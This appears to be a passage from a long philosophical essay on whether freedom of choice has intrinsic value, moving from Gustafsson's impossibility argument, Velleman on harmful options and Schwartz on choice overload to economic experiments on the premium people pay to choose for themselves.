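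Cote develops Hurka's idea into a measure of the intrinsic value of freedom. He multiplies two numbers. One is the diversity of the set minus 1, where a single option has a diversity of exactly 1. The other is the sum of the options' quality scores, which run from 0 to 1. An option scores higher the more widely having it would make a person responsible for what they do, so a terrible alternative scores low because it often gives people an excuse. With invented figures, suppose that all three insurance options score 1, that {buy, skip} has a diversity of 1.6, and that {buy, skip, free} has a diversity of 2.1:

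- {buy} and {free}: (1 − 1) × 1 = 0
- {buy, skip}: (1.6 − 1) × 2 = 1.2
- {buy, skip, free}: (2.1 − 1) × 3 = 3.3

This measure meets Gustafsson's other four conditions in the insurance case, so rejecting the Insignificance of Dominated Options is enough to avoid the contradiction. But the measure also implies that a person with a free policy gains something good in itself when the insurer gives them the option to pay for it.

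### Options worth choosing

Someone who finds that hard to accept may say that only options a person could rationally choose add to the value of their freedom. The set {buy, skip} has two such options, but {buy, skip, free} has only one, because it would be irrational to pay for insurance or go without it when one could have it for free. On this view, adding the free offer makes the person's freedom of choice less valuable, and the Harmlessness of Expansions is false. This fits Berlin's and Raz's reasons for valuing choice, since the free policy removes the conflict between safety and saving money.

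Gustafsson objects with a case in which the free policy is only slightly better than a person's favourite. With invented numbers, suppose a cautious woman values buying at 100, skipping at 40 and the free policy at 101. Her bold brother values skipping at 100, buying at 40 and the free policy at 101. The free offer is worth one point to each. But on this view it also takes away a choice they strongly disagree about, which should be a substantial loss. If that loss is worth more than one point, both are worse off because someone offered them another good option and left the old ones in place. Gustafsson thinks no liberal should accept this.

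The gain can be as small as we like while the loss stays the same, so a defender who says the gain always outweighs the loss must accept that the freedom is worth almost nothing. Gustafsson accepts that choosing from a good set may be better than being stuck with a single, slightly better option. But a person stuck with that option loses the others, whereas the cautious woman and her brother lose none. The objection to the view seems strong.

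### Whether one name covers several values

Jones and Sugden (1982) had already proved a similar theorem in *Evaluating choice*. In their example, a prison stops locking its cells at night, but guards will shoot any prisoner who steps outside. They held that adding an option improves a choice if and only if a rational person could prefer that option to all the others. So {stay, get shot} is better than {get shot}, but no better than {stay}. It follows that {stay} is better than {get shot}, although neither offers any choice. Gustafsson thinks a liberal could avoid this conclusion by saying that a choice made on pain of death isn't an example of valuable freedom, and that the prisoner benefits only because he isn't shot. His own theorem avoids the problem because it requires two options that a rational person could rank either way.

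Jones and Sugden drew a different lesson from their result. They thought people use "the value of choice" for at least two things, and move between them without noticing. A set may be valuable because it can satisfy many reasonable preferences, or because it requires a person to make a significant decision. Hurka's responsibility for what one turns down makes a third. Each gives a consistent ranking of the insurance sets and breaks a different one of Gustafsson's conditions:

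| What is valuable about choice | Ranking of the sets | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Catering for many reasonable preferences | {free} and {buy, skip, free} are equal best, then {buy, skip}, then {buy} | Parity of No-Choice Situations |
| Having a significant decision to make | {buy, skip} is best, and the rest are equal | Harmlessness of Expansions |
| Being responsible for what one turns down | {buy, skip, free} is best, then {buy, skip}, then {buy} and {free} are equal | Insignificance of Dominated Options |

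Gustafsson replies that the conditions should apply to the overall intrinsic value of freedom of choice, which takes all these interpretations into account, so the contradiction returns. But if each condition seems true only because we are thinking of a particular kind of value, it isn't clear why the combined value should meet all of them. A school's overall quality may depend on both its teaching and its buildings without obeying every rule that holds for buildings. Gustafsson has a better reply to the first row of the table. He argues that being stuck with a free policy isn't any sort of choice, however many people it would please. His objections about the employee and the slightly better policy apply to the other two rows. Anyone who thinks freedom of choice is good in itself therefore has to say exactly what is good about it and accept one of these awkward results. Hurka's seems easier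 to accept, since on his view nobody is ever worse off for having an extra option.

### Carter's non-specific value

The political philosopher Ian Carter offers liberals another way to defend freedom, based on a distinction between its specific and non-specific value. As Michael Garnett explains it, a liberty has specific value as a liberty to do some particular thing, such as crossing the street, and non-specific value simply as liberty.

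A woman who wins £1,000 is better off even if she can't think of anything to buy, because she will probably want something later. Similarly, a student who doesn't know what she will want at forty has a reason to keep several careers open, and the reason doesn't depend on any particular career.

*The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value* (Pellegrino 2014) distinguishes two ways in which freedom may be valuable. It may be valuable as an end in itself, which is the claim Gustafsson attacks, or as a means to many possible ends without depending on any one of them. Carter defends the instrumental version at length. Gustafsson's theorem doesn't count against it, since Gustafsson agrees that having a choice is often useful.

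The instrumental version preserves much of what liberals want. It gives people a reason to object when someone removes options they aren't using, and lawmakers a reason to protect freedom without knowing what people will do with it. It also explains some judgements that seem to show freedom is good in itself. Pellegrino describes two contented communists in the 1970s, Vasilij in Moscow and Rose in New York. Most people think Rose has the better life because she is freer. One reason may be that she could leave the party if she lost faith in it, and Vasilij couldn't.

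The value Carter describes depends on uncertainty, which the sceptic assumes away. That value can't explain why Rose would be better off if we knew for certain that neither would ever have doubts. Nor can it explain what Anna has that Ben lacks, once we grant that both would have bought the policy whatever happened.

Pellegrino agrees that Rose's life is better, but he doesn't think freedom adds any value of its own. If it did, he argues, a big enough set of worthless options would be better than a small set containing a good one. He calls this the liberal repugnant conclusion. It follows only if the value added by each further option doesn't shrink too quickly. If the first extra option added 1 point, the next a half, the next a quarter and so on, the total would never reach 2, and no number of worthless options could outweigh a good one worth 5.

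Pellegrino proposes that freedom makes other things count for more. He compares it to a joke between friends, which adds to the good of the friendship but has no value outside it. On his view, Rose's political life is better because she could have lived differently, and a man who freely wastes his life has a worse life than if he had been forced to waste it. Someone could then accept Gustafsson's conclusion and still prefer Anna's position to Ben's, if having insurance is better when one could have gone without it. But Pellegrino would still have to say which option sets have this effect, and Gustafsson's conditions would be about as plausible for ranking sets by how strongly they have it.

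### What this means for Scanlon's reasons

Gustafsson's argument concerns a value that depends only on how much freedom of choice a set of options offers. It doesn't affect instrumental value, which depends on what the choice leads to. Nor does it affect symbolic value, which doesn't depend only on the person's own options. A law that bound only immigrants would insult them, even though it would leave them no fewer options than a law that bound everyone.

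Walker's patients gain recognition as competent equals from having the opportunity to choose, even if they hand the decision back to the doctor. That recognition depends on what other people get to decide, so their case is further from the liberal claim than it may seem.

Representative value doesn't satisfy Gustafsson's conditions, nor does it need to. When the cautious woman buys insurance she could have skipped, her choice expresses her prudence. If she can also get the policy free, taking it expresses almost nothing, because everyone would take it. The extra option reduces what her choice can express, contrary to the Harmlessness of Expansions. Scanlon can accept this, since he doesn't claim that more options always make a choice more expressive.

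This kind of value casts doubt on Gustafsson's final conclusion that freedom of choice, if valuable, is merely instrumentally valuable. The husband who wants to choose his wife's present doesn't want the choice as a way of getting a better brooch. Gustafsson could say that the value lies in the present and what it means, and that his having a choice is only a condition of that meaning. On either account, the husband would have the same reason to go and look for the present.

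Gustafsson's argument matters more to Ben's complaint about the insurance law. If Ben says he has lost something merely by having no choice, he needs Hurka's argument or something like it. He doesn't need it on Scanlon's account, because there his complaint rests on the normalized value of the choice, not on what he himself would have done.

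## Whether more options are always better for the chooser

One of Gustafsson's five conditions was that adding an option never reduces a person's freedom of choice. Many people also believe that an extra option never makes the person worse off, because she can ignore it if she doesn't want it and gains if she does.

The consumer theory that Sen describes values a set of options by the best option in it, so adding an option never lowers the set's value. If a woman can choose between a holiday worth 5 to her and one worth 8, her set is worth 8. Adding a third holiday worth 3 leaves the value at 8, and adding one worth 10 raises it to 10.

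People sometimes pick the option worth 3. But in *Against the Right to Die* (1992, later revised), J. David Velleman argues that an extra option can harm people even if they always choose what is best for them. The arithmetic assumes that the second holiday is worth 8 whatever else is on offer and that being offered it does no harm, and either assumption can be false.

### Deciding, and answering for the decision

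In *Is more choice better than less?*, published as an article in 1982 and as a chapter of his book on autonomy in 1988, Gerald Dworkin argues against the view that more options are always better. He considers only cases where other things are equal. Annegarn (2014), in *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement*, gives an example of a case Dworkin leaves out. A gambler choosing between two horses gains nothing if six more enter the race, because the first two are now less likely to win.

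He counts the burden of deciding as one drawback of having more options. A family that can buy anywhere in the city has to view houses, read about schools and worry about getting it wrong, while a family that gets a house from the council has nothing to research.

The family could look at six houses and ignore the rest, which works if they can tell without looking that the rest don't matter, as most people can with a fiftieth brand of bottled water. But if one of the unseen houses might be much better than the six, deciding to stop looking is itself difficult, and they wouldn't have had to make that decision if the city had only six houses.

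The second drawback Dworkin describes is responsibility. Once he knows that he has a choice, he writes, "my failure to choose now counts against me." He has prenatal testing in mind. According to course notes from Pomona College, the case arose because doctors learned to detect conditions such as Down's syndrome before birth and the law let parents end the pregnancy. People used to see a child's Down's syndrome as something that had happened to the parents. Now others may ask the parents why they didn't have the test, even if the couple would never have considered an abortion.

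Annegarn applies this to the genetic enhancement of embryos, which doesn't yet exist in any usable form. Parents who don't want it would still have to turn it down, and would then spend years raising a child they had decided not to enhance. The philosopher Nicholas Agar told him in a letter that society might spare such parents some harm by taking the choice away from them.

Hurka and Dworkin seem to disagree about whether responsibility is welcome. Hurka thinks it is good in itself to be responsible for having turned down nine other jobs. Each may be right about his own case. A carpenter can take pride in not having become a clerk, but it is hard to see what the parents in Dworkin's case gain from becoming responsible for their child's genes, unless they wanted a say in them.

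The third way an extra option can harm the chooser is by exposing them to pressure. Velleman, drawing on Dworkin, describes a night cashier in a convenience store who would rather not be able to open the safe. If a robber pointed a gun at him, he would open it at once, which would be the right decision. Robbers know this, so his ability to open the safe gives them a reason to rob him.

Some options are also given to everyone at once. Rawls's first principle of justice gives each person the most extensive basic liberty compatible with a similar liberty for others. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin on choice*, Dworkin objected that most people want less liberty than this, since they would like to restrict, for example, the liberty to pollute. Someone who would never dump oil in a river can ignore her own liberty to do it, but her neighbours' liberty to do it can still affect her.

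### When lacking an option helps

The economist Thomas Schelling had already explained why the cashier is better off with less power in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He wrote that in bargaining, "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate." The essay later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, the seller knows this, and the seller would part with it for $16,000. Any price in between is better for both of them than no sale. If the buyer says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and he shows the seller the contract. His gain at each price is now:

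| Price | Without the bet | With the bet |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $17,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| $19,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 |

Before the bet, the seller could hold out for $19,000, since the buyer would still have gained by paying it. Now the buyer would rather walk away than pay $17,000, and the seller knows this. The bet saves the buyer up to $3,000, even though it made some of his options worse and none better.

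Schelling found the same tactic in ordinary institutions. Union officials stir up their members before a wage negotiation so that management can see the officials couldn't accept a low offer even if they wanted to. Banks put time locks on vaults. Yale, where he taught, didn't let instructors change a recorded course grade, which protected them from students pleading for a better one.

The tactic can fail. If the seller doesn't know about the restriction, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The seller might also find the third person and pay him a small sum to cancel the bet. And if the seller has meanwhile bound himself not to accept less than $19,000, there will be no sale.

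Schelling's buyer benefits from the extra option of making the bet, but only because he can't cancel it afterwards, so his case doesn't show that more options are always better. People often gain from being able to bind themselves, and they would lose that gain if they could release themselves at will. If the cashier could ask head office to unlock the safe at any time, the robber would tell him to ring head office. So at some point both the buyer and the cashier need there to be something they can't do.

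### The loss of the default

In Schelling's examples, an option harms people because of what somebody else then does. Velleman thinks a new option can also change the alternatives a person already had. For example, a woman who hasn't been invited to a dinner can be absent without having turned anyone down. Once the host invites her, she can accept or decline, but she no longer has that alternative.

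Suppose a woman receives an invitation. Staying at home uninvited would have been worth 10 to her, going is worth 6, and staying at home after refusing is worth 4, because she would feel rude. Going is now her best option, so she can sensibly accept the invitation while wishing she hadn't received it, since she would have been 4 better off without it.

A defender of the claim that adding options is harmless can reply that the host didn't add an option to her set. He replaced "home, uninvited" with two others, and the claim doesn't cover replacements. This reply uses Sen's device of describing each option so as to include its alternatives, and it has the same drawback here. Any added option would change the descriptions of the existing ones, so the claim would never apply to anything.

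An offer can also harm someone by what it implies about them. A teacher who offers a pupil extra lessons implies that the pupil is falling behind, and the pupil may lose so much confidence that he comes to need the lessons. In Scanlon's examples of symbolic value, people lose standing because others don't let them choose, whereas the pupil loses standing because he is offered a choice.

Velleman is mainly concerned with a legal right to euthanasia, which he opposes even though he believes that doctors should help some patients to die. At present, people treat a sick man's being alive as a fact that he and his family must cope with. Velleman argues that if the law offers him death, staying alive becomes his choice, and others can expect him to justify it. His family may be exhausted and short of money, and he may suspect what they think even if they say nothing. If his illness has left him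 little besides company, and he believes that refusing will lose him their respect, accepting may really be better for him than refusing, though he would have been better off still without the offer.

Velleman compares this with duelling. Where men care intensely about honour, a man who declines a duel is a coward, so it can be rational to fight. If a law makes duels impossible, there is no shame in not fighting, and most of the reasons for fighting disappear.

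He denies that the argument is paternalist in the objectionable sense, because it doesn't rely on patients making mistakes. The people who offer the choice do the harm. Nor can they get round the problem by asking first whether the patient would like to have the choice, since that question puts him in the same position. (Asking someone whether she would like to be invited to dinner is no better than inviting her.)

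*An Institutional Right to Die Neither Coercive Nor Immoral* interprets Velleman as saying that such a right has a coercive effect on the dying. Velleman's argument requires only that many patients would find it a burden to refuse, but he gives no evidence of how many would. That is a large gap, because he also accepts that some patients would benefit from the option, and a rule that spares others the offer may deny it to them. He proposes permitting doctors to offer euthanasia without ever requiring them to, which leaves a great deal to the doctor's discretion.

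He also accepts a limit to the argument. Patients are allowed to refuse treatment that is keeping them alive, and for some of them having that option may be just as much of a burden. But nobody may drug or cut people against their will, so he thinks we have no right to withhold this option, even from patients it harms.

### Jam, jeans and too much choice

Dworkin, Schelling and Velleman show that some options harm some people. The psychologist Barry Schwartz goes much further in *Self-Determination* (2000), where he claims that American society has produced an excess of freedom that makes people more dissatisfied and more often depressed.

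Schwartz's reasons include Dworkin's, which he extends from single decisions to a whole way of life. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, sets them out before criticising them. With more options, people spend more effort choosing. They think more about the good options they passed up, and they expect more of the one they picked. They are also more likely to blame themselves when it disappoints them, and they may end up choosing nothing. Schwartz's own example is buying jeans in a shop with so many styles that the purchase threatened to take all day, though the jeans he bought were fine.

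Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on this question in 2000. They set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop, with either 24 flavours of jam or 6. About 60% of passing shoppers stopped at the larger display and about 40% at the smaller one. Of those who stopped, 3% bought a jar after seeing 24 flavours and 30% after seeing 6.

*The paradox of choice*, an article in a midwifery journal, repeats a popular version of the jam study in which the shop sold ten times as much jam with the small display. The tenfold difference is only among people who stopped at a display. Of every 100 who walked past, about 2 bought jam from the large display and 12 from the small one, a six- or sevenfold difference. That is still a big effect, but the figures measure sales, and a shopper who goes home without jam she didn't need is not obviously worse off.

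Later work makes the result look less general. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) combined 50 studies and found an average effect of almost zero. As Schmidt reports, more options improved the outcome in some of the studies and worsened it in others. The differences were probably not random, but the researchers couldn't find conditions that explained them.

Alexander Chernev and colleagues (2015) proposed that choice overload depends on four factors. The first is the difficulty of the task, which increases when people are short of time or the display is confusing. The second is the complexity of the set, and choosing is easier when one option clearly stands out. The third is whether people already know what they like, since those who do suffer less from overload. The fourth is their purpose, since someone who is only browsing doesn't have to settle on anything. After accounting for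 these factors, Chernev and colleagues found that larger assortments had an overall effect on overload.

The two reviews are compatible if the conditions for overload were present in some experiments and absent in others. A hurried shopper with no favourite flavour, facing 24 similar jars, is in a bad position, and a jam enthusiast with a free afternoon in front of the same jars isn't. This gives shopkeepers a reason to think about how they lay out their shelves. It doesn't tell us that people have too much choice in general, and most of the experiments concern shopping and measure its effects over a short time. Schmidt points out that a man who spends an afternoon finding the right style of jeans can go on buying it for years. (If the shop keeps replacing the styles, he has to start again each time, as Schmidt admits.)

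### What survives of Schwartz's thesis

The evidence about whole societies counts more strongly against Schwartz than the experiments do. According to figures Schmidt cites, depression rates outside the United States were mostly stable before the pandemic, and the American increase may be due to how researchers measured it. Happiness has risen over recent decades in most other countries with data. A study of 56 countries by Ronald Inglehart and colleagues found that people were happier where they felt more free to choose how to live. But the study relied on people's own reports of how free they felt, and being happy may itself make people feel freer.

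The claim that expanding choice has made rich societies depressed therefore has little support left. There is reasonable support for the more modest claim that, under conditions like Chernev's, a large selection can tire people and make them enjoy what they choose less.

Schwartz also has an argument that the jam studies don't test. He describes pitching in a friendly softball game between mixed teams. A ball came to him, and he could throw it to the shortstop, a man, or the second baseman, a woman. The shortstop was better placed, but the women had asked the men to treat them as equals, and he wondered whether the second baseman would think he had passed her over. He hesitated, rushed the throw and sent the ball over both their heads.

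He had only two options, but he was paralysed because he didn't know whether he was there to win a softball game or to take part in a social movement. Schwartz thinks modern life often leaves people in this position, because they must now work out for themselves what makes a good student or a good husband. He compares freedom to language. People can say anything they like and be understood because grammar forbids most strings of words, and he suggests that choosing well likewise requires customs that rule out most options.

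Schwartz's claim that people need some constraints seems to be the most interesting part of his thesis, and it is hard to test. Customs make choices easier, but they also determine who has to wash up, and the women in the softball game were trying to get rid of one such custom. He leaves it to future psychologists to identify which constraints people need.

### Whether there is such a thing as enough

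Even if overload is only an occasional nuisance, people in rich countries may already have about as much choice as is worth having. On what Schmidt calls the Sufficiency View, expanding choice matters only up to a certain level, not far above what well-off people in rich liberal countries have today. He puts this level at roughly that of the richest 4% of the world's population, or at one that societies could soon reach. The strong version is that we should reduce choice above that level, while the weak version is only that further choice is hardly worth giving up anything else for.

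Schmidt defends the opposite view, which he calls Liberal Optimism: societies should treat expanding people's freedom of choice as an important goal, even far beyond that level. On his measure, every option adds something to a person's freedom, but good options add more, and so do those that lead to further options. A first car therefore adds a lot, while another brand of bottled water adds almost nothing.

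The disagreement is about Carter's non-specific value. If someone invents a treatment for vertigo, a supporter of the Sufficiency View will welcome it, because it is good for people with vertigo. Schmidt has to show that more choice is worth having apart from such particular benefits. Several of his reasons are familiar from Scanlon, Hurka and Carter, but he adds some others:

- People underestimate how much they will change, so they have better reason than they think to keep their options open.
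- Choosing well takes exploration. A person who can view only one house can't find out that the second was better.
- People learn from the way others live, so each person benefits from other people's having choices as well as from their own.

None of these reasons obviously stops applying to today's well-off Europeans, and Schmidt thinks that even if one does, the others may still apply. He also argues from history. When Dworkin published his article in 1982, income per head in northern Europe was 40–45% lower, people died younger, and society was much less tolerant of gay people. Anyone who had said then that people had enough choice would look foolish now, so we should hesitate to say it today.

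The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because a supporter of the Sufficiency View can explain those gains by what the new options were. Living longer and being able to live openly with the person one loves are good, but not merely because they add to the number of things one can do. A similar reply applies to the survey Schmidt cites, in which people, mostly Americans, said they would like to skip about 40% of their day, including 69% of the time they spent at work. Machines that did the work would be a specific benefit, as the vertigo treatment is. But Schmidt's case is stronger here, because the machines would also give people free time, which is useful for almost anything.

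The philosophers Joseph Raz and Michael Blake give a different reason for thinking that people can have enough options. They think that living autonomously is what matters, and that it requires only an adequate range of options, beyond which more add nothing. Schmidt replies with the example of a dancer who already knows that she wants to dance, and whose desire is entirely her own. If she wins the lottery and no longer needs a job, her wish to dance is no more autonomous than before, but she is much better able to live by it.

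He also suggests giving people who find choosing a burden one more option, letting someone else choose. A patient who can either pick from hundreds of insurance plans or ask an expert to pick has more freedom than one who must choose a plan herself. This would help Schwartz with his jeans but not Velleman's patient, since asking somebody else to decide whether he should go on living is at least as hard as deciding himself.

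### A harmful option and a harmful number

Schmidt's best point against the Sufficiency View is that many arguments against choice are really arguments against particular options. Tobacco kills up to half of smokers, so there is a good case for restricting it. But nobody would propose cutting everyone's income because money buys cigarettes. Restricting tobacco may even leave people with more freedom over a lifetime, since an addict who dies ten years early loses everything she could have done in those years.

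Schmidt is thinking of options that harm people who take them, but the cashier's power to open the safe harms him even if he never uses it, and the dinner invitation harms the guest however she replies. These are still objections to particular options. The cashier has no objection to choosing his own lunch, and Sophie in Styron's novel would have been better off without the choice she faced, but not with fewer choices in general. These cases refute the claim that an extra option can never hurt, but they don't support the idea that people have too many options.

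When the harm comes from the number of options, no single option is to blame. Removing any one jar from the table of 24 would have made no noticeable difference, but the shoppers might have done better with 6. The shop can keep all 24 jams and group them by fruit, which Schmidt thinks increases the customers' freedom because they can then find what is there. Arranging the cashier's options more clearly wouldn't help him, so his employer has to fit a time lock and put up a sign that tells robbers about it.

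## Experiments on what people give up to choose for themselves

Although the cashier would pay to be rid of his power to open the safe, most people would pay something to keep most of their choices, and economists and psychologists have tried to measure how much. One study, by Szrek and Baron (2007), comes close to the case of Anna and Ben. As *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020) describes it, Szrek and Baron asked people what they would pay for identical sets of insurance policies. People would pay more if they could choose a policy themselves than if someone assigned them one.

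A sceptic can easily reply that people pay for choice as a means to good insurance. Someone who can choose gets the policy that suits her best, and she may suspect that an assigned policy is the one nobody else wanted.

To measure the value of choosing itself, an experimenter has to remove the benefit of getting better outcomes. Bhattacharya (2020), in *When and why might choice in public services have intrinsic (dis)value?*, imagines two worlds. In one, families choose their children's schools. In the other, a planner who can predict every choice perfectly sends each child to the school the family would have chosen. Each child attends the same school in both worlds, so if the world with choice is still better in some way, he calls the difference the intrinsic value of choice.

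This is broader than the intrinsic value that Gustafsson attacks, since it includes the fun of visiting schools, avoiding the insult of having no say, and Scanlon's representative and symbolic values. Economists who run these experiments use "intrinsic" in a similarly broad sense, so Gustafsson could accept their results without giving up his argument.

### Pricing a choice between equally good options

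No experimenter can predict choices as well as Bhattacharya's planner. But if a person is indifferent between two options, the experimenter doesn't need to predict her choice, because the outcome is equally good for her when someone else picks. Freundt, Herz and Kopp built an experiment around this idea in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026).

Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries. Lottery A always paid 600 points with a probability of 25% and 1,600 points with a probability of 75%, which averages 1,350. Lottery B paid 600 points half the time and a larger prize the other half. A computer program varied the larger prize from one choice to the next, to find the point where the person no longer preferred either lottery. With invented answers, the search might go like this:

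1. The prize is 2,100 points, so B also averages 1,350. The participant dislikes risk and picks A.
2. The prize is 2,500, and B averages 1,550. She picks B.
3. The prize is 2,300, and she picks A. At 2,400 she picks B.
4. The program settles on 2,350, where B averages 1,475. For her, the extra 125 points just make up for the extra risk.

She then learns that one of these two lotteries will determine her earnings, and that either she or another participant will pick it. The other participant gets a fixed fee whichever lottery they pick. She sees ten offers, each with a different price for choosing herself. Someone who cared only about the results would not pay even 10 points. If she pays when the price is 60 points but lets the other participant choose when it is 70, choosing is worth about 65 points to her, or 5% of A's average. Some offers include a bonus for choosing, so that people who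 would rather not choose can show it.

The results come from 1,422 people who took part online. Freundt and colleagues left out another 370 because they could not find a point of indifference for them. The average price was 67 points, about 5% of A's average, but it conceals two opposed groups:

| | Share of participants | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 184 points |
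| Would not pay either way | 19.1% | 0 |
| Would pay to hand over the choice | 27.1% | 119 points |

The sums were tiny, since 67 points were worth less than seven pence. About 120 Swiss students who played for higher stakes in a laboratory were willing to pay 43 points on average, and the difference from the online group was not statistically significant.

The evidence that people value choice itself depends on whether the participants were indifferent between the two lotteries. Among the 743 who kept the choice and then had to make it, 49.3% picked A and 50.7% picked B. This doesn't establish indifference, because the split would look the same if half of them strongly preferred each lottery. Better evidence comes from the 49% of participants whose earlier answers were highly consistent. Freundt and colleagues estimate that choosing could have improved these participants' results by less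 than 1%, yet the participants would pay 5.6% on average to choose.

### Betting on oneself

In an older method, used in *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. The researchers separately asked them how likely they thought each person was to be right. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 60% chance of being right and her partner has a 65% chance, and the prize is $20. Betting on herself is worth $12 on average, and betting on her partner is worth $13. If she bets on herself anyway, she gives up about 8% of what she could expect to earn.

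In an experiment by Owens and colleagues, participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions. Their stated beliefs imply that they would have done so in 56.4% if they had only wanted money. The researchers estimated that participants gave up an average of 8% to 15% of their expected earnings. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) followed the same procedure with a different task and also found that people would pay for control.

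*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment in which the decision also affected other people's earnings. One participant had the right to choose a project and the effort to put into it, and could hand that right to someone else. The researchers measured the value of the right by comparing how much participants later valued the money they would get by keeping it with how much they valued the money they would get by delegating. For example, if a person would delegate only if the results were worth 115 to her, and keeping control would bring results worth 100, she values control itself at 15. Participants valued the right beyond the money it brought them. The estimate is higher than the one in the lottery experiment, perhaps partly because some people like having power over others.

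People "under-delegate" when they keep decisions they would do better to hand over. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) studied this tendency, with both gains and losses at stake, in *Are choosers losers?* *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites them, among several teams, for the finding that people dealing with other humans prefer to make the decision themselves.

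Feldhaus et al. ran an online experiment with real money and estimated the intrinsic value of choice at 8.9% of participants' endowments, the sums they started with. They conclude that a policy that restricts choice can make people worse off even if it leaves their material outcomes unchanged. Ben makes the same complaint about the insurance law. But a legislator can't tell from an average how many people would be glad to lose the choice, and in the lottery experiment more than a quarter were.

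The percentages in these studies are not directly comparable because they have different bases. The 5% is a share of a lottery's average payout, the 8–15% a share of expected earnings, and the 8.9% a share of starting money. In all of the studies, though, the average person pays a modest amount to choose for themselves.

### When choosing costs more

People also give up choice when enough money is at stake. DeCaro and colleagues first asked 79 American undergraduates to play a salesperson in a computer simulation. One electronic manager told them to handle each sale as they liked, while another ordered them to take a particular option and made them repeat the sale until they obeyed. The students rated their satisfaction with the money they won or lost. They were more satisfied with gains from their own choices than with gains made under orders, but choice made no difference to how they felt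 about losses.

The sales results were random, but the students didn't know this. They may have taken credit for the gains and blamed the losses on bad luck. If so, their extra satisfaction was partly pride in a skill they didn't have.

In a second experiment, with cards, participants preferred to choose when they stood to gain either way. Most gave up the choice when it meant much lower pay or exposed them to losses. An earlier study by Leotti and Delgado found that 64% of participants preferred a path that gave them one more choice, although both paths paid the same. Both findings are consistent with most people liking to choose, but not enough to lose much money over it. They are weak evidence of what people would give up to choose a career or a husband, since a choice between cards expresses very little about anyone.

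### Other reasons for keeping control

People may keep a decision for themselves because they overrate their own judgement. If the woman in the quiz experiment has a 50% chance of being right but believes it is 70%, she will bet on herself even if she does not value control. In an earlier version of *The Control Premium*, from 2012, participants were 20% more likely to bet on themselves than people who judge their chances accurately and want only money would be. Overconfidence explained part of this gap, but 34% of it could be explained only by a preference for control.

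Asking people for their beliefs doesn't fully solve the problem. As *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* explains, people who like betting on themselves can appear more confident than they are, and some may exaggerate because they enjoy saying good things about themselves. If participants in a quiz experiment overstate their chances, some bets they make for the sake of control will look sensible, and the measured premium will be too small. The lottery experiment avoids this problem because it involves no skill and participants can see the odds.

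Distrust of the other person also doesn't explain the lottery results well. A careless delegate can't harm the participant if both lotteries are equally good for her. Participants who said they trusted other people were no less willing to pay than those who didn't.

But participants may simply dislike having another person decide what they get. To test this, Freundt and colleagues ran the experiment again with 195 people who could hand the choice to a coin toss instead. The average amount participants would give up to choose for themselves fell from 67 points to 33, so this dislike may account for about half of the original amount. Among the 97 most consistent participants, the average was 15 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This weakens the case that people like choosing for reasons unrelated to other people, though 97 is a small group.

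Regret could make people either less or more willing to choose for themselves. A man who picks the losing lottery can blame only himself, which is a reason to let someone else pick. Another man might regret the loss more if he had left the decision to a stranger. None of these experiments separates regret from a liking for choice, or rules out that people pay for the pleasant feeling of being in control.

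| Possible reason for keeping control | Quiz bets | Lotteries, with a person as delegate | Lotteries, with a coin as delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Ruled out if people state their beliefs accurately | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Distrust of the other person's ability | Ruled out if people state their beliefs accurately | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Dislike of depending on another person | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
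| Aversion to regret | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Liking for the feeling of control | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Economists would add that people may keep a choice because they dislike randomness. Someone indifferent between A and B may still dislike not knowing which she will get if she hands the choice to a stranger or a coin. Freundt and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish this motive from a wish to choose.

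### Handing the choice to a machine

People would pay less to stop a coin from choosing for them than to stop a person. An algorithm that predicts what someone will like differs from a coin because it replaces their selection with its own. *Don't patronize me!* reports that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people refuse to use algorithms that predict far better than they do, unless they can have some small effect on the prediction. Distrust doesn't explain this well, because a small adjustment would give people little protection against a bad algorithm. It would, however, let them feel that the result was partly theirs.

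In *Taking A Load Off*, Korting studied how people feel about giving up control, in connection with schemes that control household electricity use remotely. Participants valued keeping control at 9–32% more than the decision's instrumental value to them. They seemed to overestimate how useful it would be to keep their options open. If so, some of the premium comes from a mistake that better information might correct.

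These findings don't show whether people would pay more to keep a choice from an AI system than from a person. The lottery experiment could test this with an AI as the delegate. Since both lotteries would be equally good for the participant, her doubts about the AI's competence would not affect how much she would pay.

### From valued to valuable

The 67 points show that people on average value choosing, but people can value things that do them no good, as a man does when he spends £30 on a useless cure for baldness. Whether choosing is good for people depends partly on what makes anything good for a person.

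Bhattacharya distinguishes two kinds of theory on which a person's own perspective settles whether choosing benefits them. According to desire theories, people are better off when they get what they want. If they want to choose, the payments are good evidence that choosing benefits them, and the people who would pay to delegate are better off delegating. Some desire theories count only what people would want if they fully understood the facts, so one would have to check that the payers weren't making Korting's kind of mistake.

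Theories that base the value of choice on feelings require choosing to make people feel better, even after allowing for the effort, worry and regret it brings. Payments can't show that it does, since people may wrongly expect to enjoy choosing. The evidence on satisfaction is mixed. *Choice freedom* (Botti, Iyengar and McGill, 2022) reviews experiments in which people who chose an option were more satisfied than people who got the same option without choosing. The effect appeared when people chose something for pleasure, but not when they chose it for its usefulness or couldn't tell how the options differed in quality.

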